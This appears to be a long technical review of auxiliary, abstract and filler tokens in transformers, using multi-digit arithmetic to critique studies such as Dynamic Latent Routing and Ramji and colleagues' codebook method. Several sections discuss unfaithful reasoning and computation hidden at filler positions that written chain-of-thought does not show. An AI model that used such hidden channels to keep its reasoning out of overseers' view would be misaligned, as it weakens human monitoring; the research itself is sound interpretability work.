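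A token's position also affects which components have to read it. In the simplified scratchpad of Lee and colleagues, the marker "A->" stands between a carry and the next digit, so attention has to bring the carry forward. When an auxiliary token comes directly before the digit it affects, as the previous result does in the parity task, it is already at the position where the model predicts that digit. There may be no attention head that reads such a token, so a search for the circuit that uses it should include the feed-forward layers.

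Such a circuit is much harder to find in a general-purpose language model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports three kinds of intervention on written-out addition, including an attempt to isolate the carry in the models' activations. None supported a simple causal account of how the models compute carries, but the paper notes that this doesn't show the carry information is absent.

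### When a correct token goes unused

A scratchpad stores results, but it doesn't check that each one follows from the last, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. It also doesn't force the model to use them. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) studies this with small transformers that solve problems of the form a × b ± c in one written step. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts. For 2 × 9 − 19, the model writes 18 − 19 and then the answer, 96.

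A model could get that 96 from the written step or directly from the problem. Both routes give the right answer on every correct training example, and they come apart only when an experimenter changes the written 18 to, say, 30:

| What the answer depends on | Answer after 18 − 19 | Answer after 30 − 19 |
|---|---|---|
| The written step | 96 | 11 |
| The problem | 96 | 96 |
| Both | 96 | Close to a random guess |

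Wang and colleagues replaced the written number with a random one in 1,000 test problems and measured how often the model's preferred answer stayed the same. After training on correct examples, the answer almost always changed, so the models were using the written step. They attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since answering from the written step takes one operation and answering from the problem takes two. When they made the first step harder, the models kept using the written number even if more of the training examples contained errors.

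The models stopped using the written steps when the error rate in those steps passed a threshold, and the change was abrupt. The threshold depended on how reliable the problems themselves were. In one run, 1% of the problems and 10% of the written steps contained a random number. The model first relied on the written step, then on both the step and the problem, and finally on the problem alone. An experimenter could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on when training stopped.

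Lee and colleagues also filled their simplified scratchpads with random digits and carries, leaving only the final answers correct. The model still reached full accuracy, but it needed more examples than with correct scratchpads. A model can therefore learn to add while ignoring what its scratchpad contains. A model trained on correct scratchpads may still use their contents, and the smaller number of examples it needed suggests that they help.

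A model might also ignore a written value because it has already computed that value. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looked for this in language models that write one intermediate value before the answer, and found no evidence that the models had computed the value before they began their chain of thought.

Some failures are visible without any intervention. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained 12-layer transformers on questions about 1,000 invented entities, such as which of three has the highest value for some attribute. During training, the models went through a period in which they often gave the right answer after the wrong steps, so the answer can't have depended on those steps being correct. The gap later closed. (It may overstate the problem, because the steps also had to be in the right order to count as correct.)

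The opposite pattern appeared when a model had to find the one entity that met two conditions. It first listed the candidates for each condition and then named the entity on both lists. For entities that had not appeared in the multi-step training examples, the written steps were right 93% of the time and the answer 1% of the time. The model could produce the lists but not find the entity they shared. Counting how many tokens match their sub-tasks would give a high score here, even though the answer was almost always wrong.

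A changed answer can also mislead. In a plain sum, the units digit comes last and depends only on the two units digits in the problem. But when Lee and colleagues replaced the first two digits of the answer with random wrong ones, the model got the units digit right only 49.88% of the time. The earlier digits contained no information it needed, so the wrong ones must have disrupted the calculation in some other way. When the researchers changed only the middle digit, by one, accuracy was 99.85%.

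## Training a model to invent its own tokens

Scratchpad examples contain the correct carry at every step, so training can penalise a model for writing a different one. Tokens with no preset meaning have no correct value to train against. The training example for 347 + 256 includes the answer, 603, but doesn't specify whether the symbol before the 6 should be K or P, and a model that swapped K and P everywhere would be equally good.

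In principle, training could consider every possible run of tokens at once. Ramji and colleagues write the probability of the right answer as a sum over all of them:

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Here x is the problem, y is the answer, and z is a run of auxiliary tokens. Each term is the probability that the model writes z, times the probability that it then gives the right answer. But there are about 22 billion possible runs of seven tokens from a codebook of 30, and 2⁷⁶⁸ possible runs of 128 tokens from a codebook of 64.

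Gradient descent doesn't help with the choice of symbol either. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, but a small change usually leaves the model's choice the same, so the calculation can't show that P would have been better than K. A new symbol also starts with a random vector that the rest of the network hasn't learned to use, and as long as the model ignores the symbols, none of them works better than any other. A training method therefore has to supply some other reason to prefer one symbol.

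### Compressing written reasoning

*Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derives its training targets from existing written reasoning. A separate model learns to convert that reasoning into a shorter sequence of symbols, and the language model then learns to predict those symbols.

The separate model uses vector quantisation. In the standard version, an encoder turns a stretch of text into a vector, then replaces that vector with the nearest one in a fixed list. The position in the list is the symbol. A decoder is then trained to rebuild the text, and a symbol gets its meaning from this need to rebuild. Two stretches can share a symbol without much loss only if the decoder can recover both from the same vector and its surroundings.

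In one of the paper's examples, each auxiliary token replaces 16 text tokens, so the first 32 tokens of the reasoning become two symbols and the rest stay as text. The language model trains on the sequence

P ⊕ [z₁, …, z_{m/r}, c_{m+1}, …, c_t] ⊕ S

where P is the prompt, S is the solution, the z's are auxiliary tokens, the c's are the remaining text tokens and ⊕ joins sequences together. The number of text tokens replaced is m, and r is the number that each symbol replaces. Su and colleagues vary m at random during training, so the model sees reasoning in many degrees of compression.

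This method lets a researcher look up which text each symbol replaced in the training data. If we compressed a scratchpad this way, one stretch might be "7+6+0=13, A->3, C->1", and we could check whether its symbol also replaces other steps that write a 3 and carry a 1. But the stretches have a fixed length, so one may start halfway through a step and end halfway through the next. A compressor trained to rebuild the text may also keep the wording of a step but lose its carry.

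A symbol's meaning may also depend on its context. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026) describes a similar system in which two paraphrases of a sentence about climate change and farming shared some of their symbols. But the same symbols produced different text in different contexts, because the neighbouring symbols and the text already written narrowed the meaning. If an arithmetic model used its tokens like this, one symbol could mark a carry in one column and something else in another, and counting the symbol without regard to context would miss both uses.

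The method also seems to need a lot of training. When Yu and colleagues trained language models for a single pass through each of four question sets, it often did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. They think the new symbols make the text differ from what a model was pretrained on, so the model needs more training to adapt.

### A bottleneck between the reasoning and the answer

Ramji and colleagues also begin with written reasoning, but no separate model assigns the symbols. The attention mask that hides the reasoning from the answer lets each part read the following:

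| Part of the sequence | What it can read |
|---|---|
| Auxiliary tokens | The problem, the written reasoning and earlier auxiliary tokens |
| Answer | The problem, the auxiliary tokens and earlier parts of the answer |

With this mask, the written reasoning can improve the answer only through the auxiliary positions, so training pushes the model to put useful information there. In the first round, each written step gets a random number of random symbols, from one up to half the number of its text tokens. Choosing the symbols uniformly worked better than cycling through the alphabet or drawing them from a power law. From the second round on, the model writes the symbols itself after reading the problem and the reasoning, so the choice of symbol can begin to carry information.

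The inequality from this phase, I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z), follows from a general rule called the data-processing inequality. It limits only the activations H, because both sides treat the token identities Z as already known, so anything that the identities reveal about the reasoning drops out. To include the identities, we can apply the same rule to Z and H together:

I(C; Y | X) ≤ I(C; Z | X) + I(C; H | X, Z)

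The first term on the right is the information in the identities. With 64 symbols and at most 128 tokens, it can't exceed about 768 bits. The second term can be far larger, so training can reduce the error on the answer even if the first term stays close to zero.

The mask also doesn't determine which part of the reasoning the auxiliary positions pass on. Written reasoning usually reaches the answer before it ends, so they could pass on only the answer. Ramji and colleagues limit this in the next phase, self-distillation, by removing the written reasoning. The model writes auxiliary tokens from the problem alone, choosing only from the codebook, then trains on those tokens followed by the correct answer. This phase doesn't select better tokens, because the model imitates whatever it wrote. The warm-up alternates the two phases for three rounds.

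Reinforcement learning then puts pressure on the choice of symbols directly. The model makes K attempts at a problem, each with its own tokens and answer, and a second language model scores them. Each attempt gets an advantage

Aₖ = (Rₖ − average score) / (spread of the scores + ε)

where Rₖ is its score and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes every token in an attempt with a positive advantage more likely and every token in an attempt with a negative one less likely. Runs of symbols that tend to come before good answers should become more common. But the same update also changes how the model writes its answers, so a higher score after this stage may owe nothing to better symbols.

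### What the abstract tokens achieve on mathematics

Ramji and colleagues used a codebook of 64 tokens and traces of up to 128 tokens. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500. The token counts are averages and include both the reasoning and the response.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
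| None beyond the original model | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Filler tokens before the response | 78.6% | 142 |
| Answers without written reasoning | 85.8% | 394 |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| Auxiliary tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| Auxiliary tokens, warm-up only | 88.0% | 173 |
| Auxiliary tokens, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 |

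The complete method came within 1.8 points (nine problems out of 500) of the model that reasons in words, and it used less than a tenth as many tokens. Without the warm-up, the model was no better after a million attempts of reinforcement learning than at the start, so it evidently didn't learn to use the new symbols by trial and error alone.

The model with filler tokens didn't have the warm-up from written reasoning, so its low score doesn't establish that the tokens' identities make the difference. A fairer control would use the complete recipe with a codebook of one symbol, so that traces could differ only in length. If one symbol did nearly as well as 64, most of the gain would have to come from the activations. Ramji and colleagues varied the codebook from 1 to 512 symbols and report that the trends persist across sizes.

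The saving is smaller on harder problems. On AIME'25, a set of competition questions, the model with auxiliary tokens got 24.4% right using an average of 3,438 tokens, while the model that reasons in words got 25.6% right using an average of 9,343. A trace has at most 128 auxiliary tokens, so the response after it must average more than 3,300 tokens. The model apparently still did much of its reasoning on these questions in ordinary text, after the trace ended.

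### Search, select, update

Yu and colleagues need no written reasoning. Their method, Dynamic Latent Routing (DLR), learns the symbols and their use in a single stage. Each training step has three parts:

1. Search: a small component called the routing head proposes several runs of symbols for a training example.
2. Select: the model computes how probable the correct text is with each run, and keeps the run that makes it most probable.
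3. Update: training adjusts the model, the codebook and the routing head to favour the selected run.

Suppose that for 347 + 256, one candidate has K before the first digit and another has P. By chance, the model gives the correct digit, 6, a probability of 0.5 after K and 0.4 after P, so the candidate with K scores higher. The update makes 6 more likely after K and makes the routing head more likely to propose K for this problem. If K also scores higher on other sums where a carry reaches the hundreds column, the small initial difference grows, and K comes to mark a carry.

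The same process could just as well turn K into a name for the digit 6, because nothing in the method favours parts of the calculation over parts of the answer. Selection depends only on how probable the correct text becomes, and a token that names the next digit is ideal for raising that probability. The routing head prevents this because it must propose the token before the digit is known, and a carry may be easier to predict.

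The full objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, has four terms:

L = −log p(x) − log [p(x | a) / sg(p(x))] − α₁ log p(a | x) + α₂ KL(p(a) ‖ p_Zipf(a))

Here x is the complete text, a is the selected run of symbols, and α₁ and α₂ are weights.

| Term | What it trains |
|---|---|
| Generalist: −log p(x) | Predicting the text without any symbols |
| Information gain: −log [p(x \| a) / sg(p(x))] | Predicting the text with the selected symbols |
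| Policy: −log p(a \| x) | Proposing the selected symbols next time |
| Regularisation: KL(p(a) ‖ p_Zipf(a)) | Keeping the overall use of symbols close to a fixed power law |

The information-gain term changes the weights exactly as −log p(x | a) would, even though it is written as a reward for doing better with the symbols than without them. The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats p(x) as a constant in this term, and a constant has no effect on the update. The selection doesn't depend on p(x) either, because it is the same for every candidate.

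Yu and colleagues replaced the first two terms with −log p(x | a) in five language models, and average accuracy on each question set fell by 1.8 to 4.8 points. They conclude that the contrast with the model's performance without symbols helps. Since the ratio adds nothing to the update, the drop in accuracy more likely comes from removing the generalist term.

The policy term mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.4 to 23.7 points. The search also needs distinct candidates. Accuracy fell by five points on average when the routing head proposed only one run, and by about seven when it always proposed its top-ranked run, which made all the candidates identical.

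The method's name reflects a theorem about planning. Yu and colleagues prove that when rewards change over time, a search that joins short policies end to end can find the best way to reach a goal. This is why they hope each symbol will come to represent a sub-task. But the theorem assumes that the environment determines the rewards, whereas the reward in DLR, log p(x | a), changes as the model trains. They acknowledge that the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its results.

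### The arithmetic experiment

The main arithmetic model has two layers with one attention head each, vectors of 128 numbers and a codebook of 30 symbols. It uses one symbol for each answer digit, or seven per problem. It trains for 20 passes through 100,000 additions and subtractions in batches of 64, which is about 31,000 updates. Yu and colleagues give its size as about 0.1 million parameters, but two standard layers of these widths would have almost 0.4 million, even without the vectors for the symbols. During the test, the model continues from its own earlier digits, even if they are wrong.

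The table gives the accuracy of each shape of model after ordinary fine-tuning without the tokens, then with them.

| Training problems | 1 layer, 2 heads, width 256 | 1 layer, 3 heads, width 510 | 2 layers, 1 head, width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% → 19% | 36% → 52% | 16% → 36% |
| 25,000 | 32% → 26% | 46% → 60% | 40% → 55% |
| 50,000 | 44% → 65% | 53% → 72% | 59% → 87% |
| 75,000 | – | – | 75% → 87% |
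| 100,000 | 49% → 65% | 67% → 83% | 73% → 95% |

The tokens raised accuracy in 12 of the 13 settings. On the deepest addition cascades, they raised it in all 13, by between 5 and 50 points. The main model got 97% of those cascades right with tokens, which implies that the plain version got about 64%. Subtraction was harder. The model with tokens got every random subtraction right, but only 85% of the problems in which a borrow passes through four columns and 57% of those in which it passes through five.

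Too little training can't be the whole reason the tokens lowered accuracy in one case. Yu and colleagues give that explanation because accuracy was still rising when training stopped, but the tokens helped when the same model trained on 10,000 problems with fewer than half as many updates. Even in the case where they lowered overall accuracy, the tokens raised it by 10 points on the deepest addition cascades, so the model must have lost accuracy on other problems.

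The smaller differences are hard to judge because the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The plain version of the main model did slightly worse with 100,000 problems than with 75,000, which may be due to this variation. Each group in the test has only 100 problems, so a gain of 5 points on one group could easily be chance. But most of the overall gains are much larger, and they appear in all three shapes of model. There is little doubt that the models with tokens scored higher on this test, but the reason is less clear.

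### Inserted symbols or added vectors

The general description of DLR doesn't quite fit the arithmetic experiment. In the general method, the symbols never enter the text. When the routing head picks symbol k, the model adds a vector to its activations at one chosen layer:

h ← h + α·eₖ

Here h is the activation vector at a position, eₖ is the learned vector for symbol k and α is a fixed scale. Yu and colleagues present this as an advantage over methods that insert extra tokens, because it keeps the text in the form the model was trained on. In the arithmetic experiment, however, they describe inserting one code per answer digit, which the model emits as it generates the answer. To remove the codes, they replace each one with the embedding of a neutral symbol, which suggests that the codes were tokens in the sequence.

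Several details suggest that the arithmetic models may come from an earlier version of the method. The general method assigns codes to both the question and the response, but the arithmetic model has them only for answer digits. The list of arithmetic settings includes no layer or scale for adding vectors, and it gives the information-gain term a weight of 10, although the weight is 1 elsewhere in the paper. The file name of the main model also contains "sorl" instead of "dlr". The code would show whether they do come from an earlier version. An appendix refers to released code, but according to the checklist at the end of the paper, the code will be released only on publication.

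The difference matters because an inserted token adds a position, which gives the model another pass through both layers before each digit, even if every inserted token is the same. An added vector provides no extra pass, since the model computes it from the activations at a position and adds it back at the same position. If the arithmetic codes are inserted tokens, some of the improvement from 73% to 95% may come from the extra computation. Training a model with the same filler token before each digit would show how much. Yu and colleagues tried a one-symbol codebook on question answering, but on arithmetic they compared the full method only with the plain model.

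The generalist term should teach the model to add without any codes, yet accuracy falls to 0.1% when the neutral symbol replaces them. Either the arithmetic models were trained without this term, or the neutral symbol disrupts them in a way that leaving out the codes would not.

### Does the test procedure use the answer?

During training, DLR uses the correct answer to choose the symbols, keeping the run that makes the correct text most probable. This is fine as long as the correct answer isn't used during testing. Yu and colleagues write that at test time the model generates digits from its own predictions, and that the codes come from a "search-then-recurse procedure (matching training)".

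If the match includes the selection step, the correct answer helps to choose the codes, which can then leak information about it to the model. There is no leak if the procedure takes the routing head's first choice or ranks the candidates by the probability the model assigns to its own digits. The statement that the model uses its own predictions suggests there is no leak, but a program could continue from the model's own digits and still use the correct ones to choose the codes.

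A leak could have a large effect. Suppose the routing head proposes eight runs per problem, the number in the main question-answering experiments, and each has an independent 31% chance of leading to the right answer. Someone who knows the answer and can pick the best run will then succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.31)⁸ ≈ 95%

Real candidates come from the same routing head and resemble each other, so the true effect would be smaller. It also depends on how often the model searches. A choice among eight runs can convey at most 3 bits, so one search per problem would provide far too little information to specify a seven-digit answer. But if the model searches again before every digit, as "recurse" might suggest, the codes could receive up to 3 bits per digit, close to the 3.32 bits needed to specify one.

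The results don't settle the question. The drop to 0.1% fits both readings, because a model that received the answer through its codes would also fail without them. The low score on the deepest borrows and the one setting in which the codes lowered accuracy are weak evidence against a strong leak, although a poorly trained model might fail to use leaked hints.

Anyone with the source code could check this quickly by replacing the correct answers in the test file with wrong ones. The codes for each problem should stay exactly the same. It would also help to measure accuracy using the routing head's first choice, without any search. The same concern doesn't apply to Ramji and colleagues' model, which writes its tokens from the problem alone before it gives an answer.

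### Collapse, unused tokens and dominant tokens

The feedback that gives a symbol its meaning can also make it crowd out the others, a failure called codebook collapse. If K wins slightly more often than other symbols, its vector gets more training, so runs with K score better and the routing head proposes K more often. Eventually every candidate consists almost entirely of K's, so the search has no real alternatives to choose between and the auxiliary tokens become filler.

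Yu and colleagues saw this happen in language models when they removed the regularisation term. The share of the codebook in use fell to about one symbol in 32, but accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 7.4 points, so someone tracking accuracy alone could easily miss a complete collapse.

The regularisation term prevents collapse by comparing the frequency of each pair of adjacent symbols with a fixed target. The target discourages immediate repeats and follows Zipf's law, in which a few words of a language are very common and most are rare. This keeps many symbols in use, but it also influences which patterns researchers later find. If a symbol's frequency is proportional to one over its rank, the most common of 30 symbols fills 25% of the positions and the rarest less than 1%. Each token then carries about 4.1 bits on average, compared with 4.9 if all the symbols were equally common. A dominant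 symbol therefore results partly from the training objective. In the arithmetic test, the most common token, t1, fills about 35% of the positions.

The regularisation term's penalty on repeated tokens could affect how the model encodes cascades of carries. In 959,271 + 040,756, four neighbouring columns each have digits that sum to 9 and receive a carry, so the simplest code would mark all four with the same symbol. The model can avoid the penalty by using different symbols for different columns. If the tokens turn out to be tied to particular answer positions, the penalty may be part of the reason.

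Unused tokens are a less serious problem. Seven of the 30 arithmetic tokens never appeared in the test, and Yu and colleagues' language models used between 31% and 100% of their codebooks. A three-way carry state needs only three symbols, so a model can leave most of its codebook unused and still distinguish every case that matters for the carries.

Ramji and colleagues use no training term that imposes a pattern on the codebook. Their symbols began with equal frequencies, but after the warm-up a few were common and some barely appeared. During reinforcement learning, one token, labelled F, became far more common than the others, while some of the rare ones became more frequent. Ramji and colleagues compare the resulting power law to the one in human language and suggest that the model uses F in many different settings. Alternatively, F may have become something close to a filler token, which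 appears everywhere because its identity makes little difference. A plot of how often each token occurs would look the same in both cases.

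## Checking that the answer depends on the tokens

Yu and colleagues' main arithmetic model scored 95% with auxiliary tokens and 73% without them. Later steps may use the tokens to locate the carries, which would explain the gain. But each inserted token also gives the model an extra position before a digit, and the model may do useful computation there regardless of which symbol it wrote. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to remove the information in the tokens but keep the extra positions.

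### Four ways to remove the message

Suppose a model has learned to write K before an answer digit whose column receives a carry, and P before any other digit. For 347 + 256 = 603, it writes K 6 K 0 P 3. The table lists four ways to disturb these tokens, starting with the one that removes the most.

| Intervention | Tokens before 6, 0 and 3 | What it removes | What lower accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
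| Constant filler throughout training | The same dot each time, in a new model | Any message in the identities, from the start | A model of this size needs a message to do well |
| Knockout | The same neutral symbol each time | All the identities, after training | The trained model can't do without them |
| Random replacement | T, P, R | All the identities, with false ones in their place | The trained model reads them |
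| Shuffling within a problem | P, K, K | Only the match between tokens and digits | It matters which token precedes which digit |

Only the first method involves training a second model, which shows whether a model of this size could have learned to do without a message. But if the model with dots does badly, that doesn't prove the original model reads K, since the original model's training may have helped in some other way. We therefore need both kinds of test.

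None of the four shows whether K stands for a carry or for a whole digit. That takes swaps of single tokens.

### What extra positions can do in theory

Early results with filler tokens were mixed. Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced the written reasoning of commercial language models with dots and found no benefit. Goyal and colleagues, in *Think Before You Speak* (2023), had more success with "pause tokens" included from the start of training. Their model read up to 50 of them before responding and improved on common-sense questions and school mathematics. Adding the tokens only during fine-tuning gave less consistent gains. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), trained small transformers to compute over rows of dots. *Reading Between the Dots* notes that this worked only when the training data included written reasoning that the model could carry out in parallel.

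Two later theoretical papers examine what transformers can compute with filler. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) treat filler as a chain of thought in which every token is blank. They prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in the class TC⁰ if the number of blanks can grow as any fixed power of the input length. A problem is in TC⁰ if a circuit can solve it with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. In the proof, each blank represents one combination of input positions. The model checks a condition for every combination in parallel and combines the results in later layers.

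Blank tokens could help a model work out the carries in addition. A carry reaches a column if some column to its right adds to 10 or more and every column in between adds to 9. A six-digit sum has 21 pairs of a starting column and a receiving column. In principle, the model could use each of 21 blanks to check one pair, and so work out every carry without writing any informative symbols. Each answer digit would then depend only on the digits in its column and whether any of the checks for that column had succeeded.

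London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, prove that transformers with blanks can solve some problems that transformers without them can't, if the models store each number with a fixed precision. Merrill and Sabharwal don't prove this. In London and Kanade's construction, each blank represents a gate or a wire of a circuit. One transformer layer copies values onto the wires, and the next combines them at the gates. Without blanks, a model can only simulate circuits up to a certain size, and some problems need larger ones. For models whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, London and Kanade couldn't prove that blanks let a model solve more problems. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that the power of transformers with blanks depends mainly on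 their precision and number of layers, and hardly on their width or type of attention.

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow longer, so we can't use them to determine whether seven fillers would help with a six-digit sum. Fillers allow more work in parallel but no more steps in sequence, unlike written tokens, which the model can build on one after another. Even if a solution exists, training may not find it.

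London and Kanade ran into this last problem when they trained a two-layer model to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. With only the final answer as a training target, the model never beat chance, with or without blanks. It learned the task once each blank had its own target: whether the string contains at least one 1, at least two, and so on. For 1011 these targets are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their alternating sum, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0, gives the answer. With blanks and these targets, the model did well on strings much longer than 100 bits. A model without blanks had fallen to chance by 100 bits, even with intermediate targets suited to its design.

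### Filler tokens in large models

Some recent language models benefit from filler without any special training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler before they answered. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic. Several other models did not improve on one task or the other. Qwen3-235B improved on neither with the numbers, although other filler symbols did improve its multiplication.

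*Reading Between the Dots* reports a larger effect for DeepSeek V3, whose accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61% with filler dots. The dots helped only when they came between the question and the answer. In that case, the answer position attended much less to the question and more to the dots, which in turn attended to the question.

The researchers tested whether the answer depends on what the model computes at the dots. They took two problems with the same arithmetic but different intermediate values and copied the stored activations at 100 dots from one problem into the other. The answer changed 35% of the time, and 6% of the time it became the answer to the other problem. The dots were identical in both problems, so their identities can't explain the effect. The result shows that the bypass exists in practice, although most of the changed answers were wrong for both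 problems.

Filler can also help when the filler positions do no work on the question. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented these positions from attending to anything before them, Qwen3-235B still improved at multiplication in one setting. The extra positions may have changed how the model distributes its attention. A control model with constant filler accounts for both kinds of benefit, because it has the same positions and can use them in any way that doesn't require the tokens to carry a message.

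Another of their experiments shows why a control has to keep those positions. They trained Qwen3-235B to write some reasoning about each of two questions and then answer the second, and penalised it if the first piece of reasoning touched on the second question. Removing the first piece lowered accuracy on the second question from 96.5% to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored the lost accuracy. The drop therefore came from having no token in that position, and isn't evidence that the first piece carried hidden information about the second question.

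### A space that holds a carry

The closest parallel in arithmetic to the auxiliary tokens comes from Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. They trained six-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps. In one format the digits are next to each other, as in 0123\*0456=00056088, and in the other they are separated by spaces. The best model with spaces got 89% of the products exactly right, and two more training runs reached 80% and 78%. The model without spaces got 1%.

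Since a transformer predicts each symbol from the position before it, the model computes each answer digit at a space. The space is always the same symbol, but the activations there vary with the carry. For one middle column, Satariyan and colleagues plotted these activations after the fourth layer, and the points formed a ring, arranged in order of the carry. (Carries in multiplication can be much larger than 1, and in these data they go up to 30.)

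To see whether the model uses this information, they replaced the activations at one space with those from another problem. They chose the two problems so that the digit products in the column had the same or nearly the same sum, but the incoming carries differed. Suppose the products add to 47 in both problems, and the carry is 10 in the first and 5 in the second. The totals are then 57 and 52, so the digits are 7 and 2. If the space holds the carry, copying its activations from the second problem into the first should change the 7 to a 2.

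In the fourth column from the right, which they examined most closely, the digit changed as predicted in 46% of cases when they copied the activations after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. They did not count the sixth and last layer as evidence, because its activations at that position determine the digit by themselves. In the next column to the left, the effect first appeared at the space before a neighbouring digit. Testing one position at a time could therefore miss a carry that the model stores elsewhere.

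So a model can do useful arithmetic at an auxiliary position whose symbol carries no information about the problem. But the experiment doesn't establish why the spaces help. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space gives the model a position with no other function, whereas a digit's position must represent that digit and predict the next one. The spaces also add computation and separate the digits of the question. The format without spaces had only one training run, and because the column sums were matched, the copied activations could hold the column's total instead of the carry. Neither limit affects the main point about auxiliary tokens, since both the total and the carry would be in the activations.

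### What happens when the arithmetic model loses its tokens

Yu and colleagues applied the last three interventions to their main arithmetic model. For the knockout, they replaced every token with the symbol [UNK], and for random replacement, they drew each token from the full codebook of 30 with equal probability. The table shows the percentage of problems the model answered correctly. The cascade depths come from the paper.

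| Problems | Intact | Shuffled | Random | Knocked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition without carries | 100 | 24 | 28 | 0 |
| Random addition | 100 | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Carry cascade, depth 3 | 96 | 28 | 14 | 0 |
| Carry cascade, depth 4 | 99 | 25 | 13 | 0 |
| Carry cascade, depth 5 | 99 | 23 | 19 | 0 |
| Carry cascade, depth 6 | 97 | 27 | 15 | 0 |
| Random subtraction | 100 | 46 | 12 | 0 |
| Borrow cascade, depth 3 | 100 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
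| Borrow cascade, depth 4 | 85 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Borrow cascade, depth 5 | 57 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| All 2,600 problems | 95.5 | 26.6 | 12.3 | 0.1 |

A highlighted summary in the paper says that shuffled tokens reduce accuracy on cascades more than random tokens do, but the table shows the reverse for all seven groups of cascades. On the four groups of carry cascades, accuracy averages 26% with shuffled tokens and 15% with random ones. Each average covers 400 problems, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's more detailed commentary matches the table, so the summary is probably wrong.

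That commentary attributes the difference to where the tokens come from: a shuffled cascade token usually comes from another cascade position, so the model makes a small, systematic carry error. But the table counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right, so a small error lowers accuracy as much as a large one. The gap is also largest on random subtraction (46% accuracy with shuffled tokens, 12% with random ones), where most problems have no long cascade, so something other than cascades must account for at least part of the difference.

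The knockout result, which looks the most dramatic, fits the carry account badly because the model also fails on every sum without carries. Either the tokens hold more than carries, or the neutral symbol disrupts the model in some other way.

The plain model of the same shape gets 73% without any auxiliary tokens, so the fall from 95.5% to 0.1% also doesn't measure how much the tokens contribute to solving the task.

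### Could the replacement symbol be the problem?

A replacement symbol can ruin a model's output for reasons unrelated to any information in the token it replaced. For most of the models in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), inserting more than 64 padding symbols severely lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions, even though other fillers had raised it by up to 12 points. Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from about 90% to almost 0% when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours. The model had switched from short answers to long ones. The drop can't be explained by the loss of information in the filler, because the baseline had no filler.

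We can check for such an effect in the arithmetic model by comparing two rows of the experiment. Neither random tokens nor the neutral symbol contain information about the problem, yet the model gets 12.3% right with random tokens and 0.1% with the neutral symbol. Lost information can't explain that difference. The neutral symbol seems to lower accuracy in some additional way, perhaps because the model rarely or never saw it in training, or because the model treats it as having a specific meaning.

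The 12.3% also understates how much the model can still do, because a problem counts as correct only if all seven digits of the answer are. If errors were independent, the model would need to get about 74% of digits right to get 12.3% of complete answers right. Real errors are probably not independent, but the 74% estimate suggests that the model works out much of each digit from the problem itself. The paper doesn't report accuracy for each digit, which would show whether the errors fall mainly in columns that receive a carry.

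Random replacement has its own version of the unfamiliar-symbol problem. Seven of the 30 tokens never appeared when the model chose its own tokens on the test. If an experimenter draws seven tokens at random from all 30, the chance that at least one of them comes from this unused group is

1 − (23/30)⁷ ≈ 84%

Most of the randomised problems therefore contained a symbol that the model rarely uses, and that symbol may have caused some of the damage.

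To test with a familiar neutral symbol, it is simpler to use a token the model was already trained on than to add a new one to training. An experimenter could fill all seven positions with the most common token, then repeat the test with each of the other tokens and report the highest accuracy. If even that accuracy were near zero, the choice of neutral symbol would be unlikely to explain it. Adding a new symbol to training, for instance by replacing a tenth of the auxiliary tokens with it, would also train the model to answer without those tokens, so it could create the bypass that the experimenter is looking for.

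Another good replacement is the entire run of tokens from a different problem. Each token is then in a position where the model uses it, often next to its usual neighbours. The run contains no information about the current problem, except where the two problems are alike. The experimenter should take the replacement from a problem with the same operation, since addition and subtraction use partly different tokens.

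### What a shuffle leaves in place

Shuffling the tokens lowers accuracy from 95.5% to 26.6%, even though the problem, the number of positions and the set of symbols stay the same. This is the strongest evidence in the table that token identities matter, because the model chose every token for that problem, so shuffling introduces no unfamiliar symbols.

But a shuffle often leaves some positions unchanged because tokens repeat. In the example K K P, a random shuffle restores the original order one time in three, because swapping the two K's has no effect. Repeats also occur in the real model, whose most common token fills about 35% of all positions. If one token fills four of the seven positions and the other three tokens all differ, a shuffle leaves an average of 2.7 positions unchanged, compared with 0.23 for random replacement.

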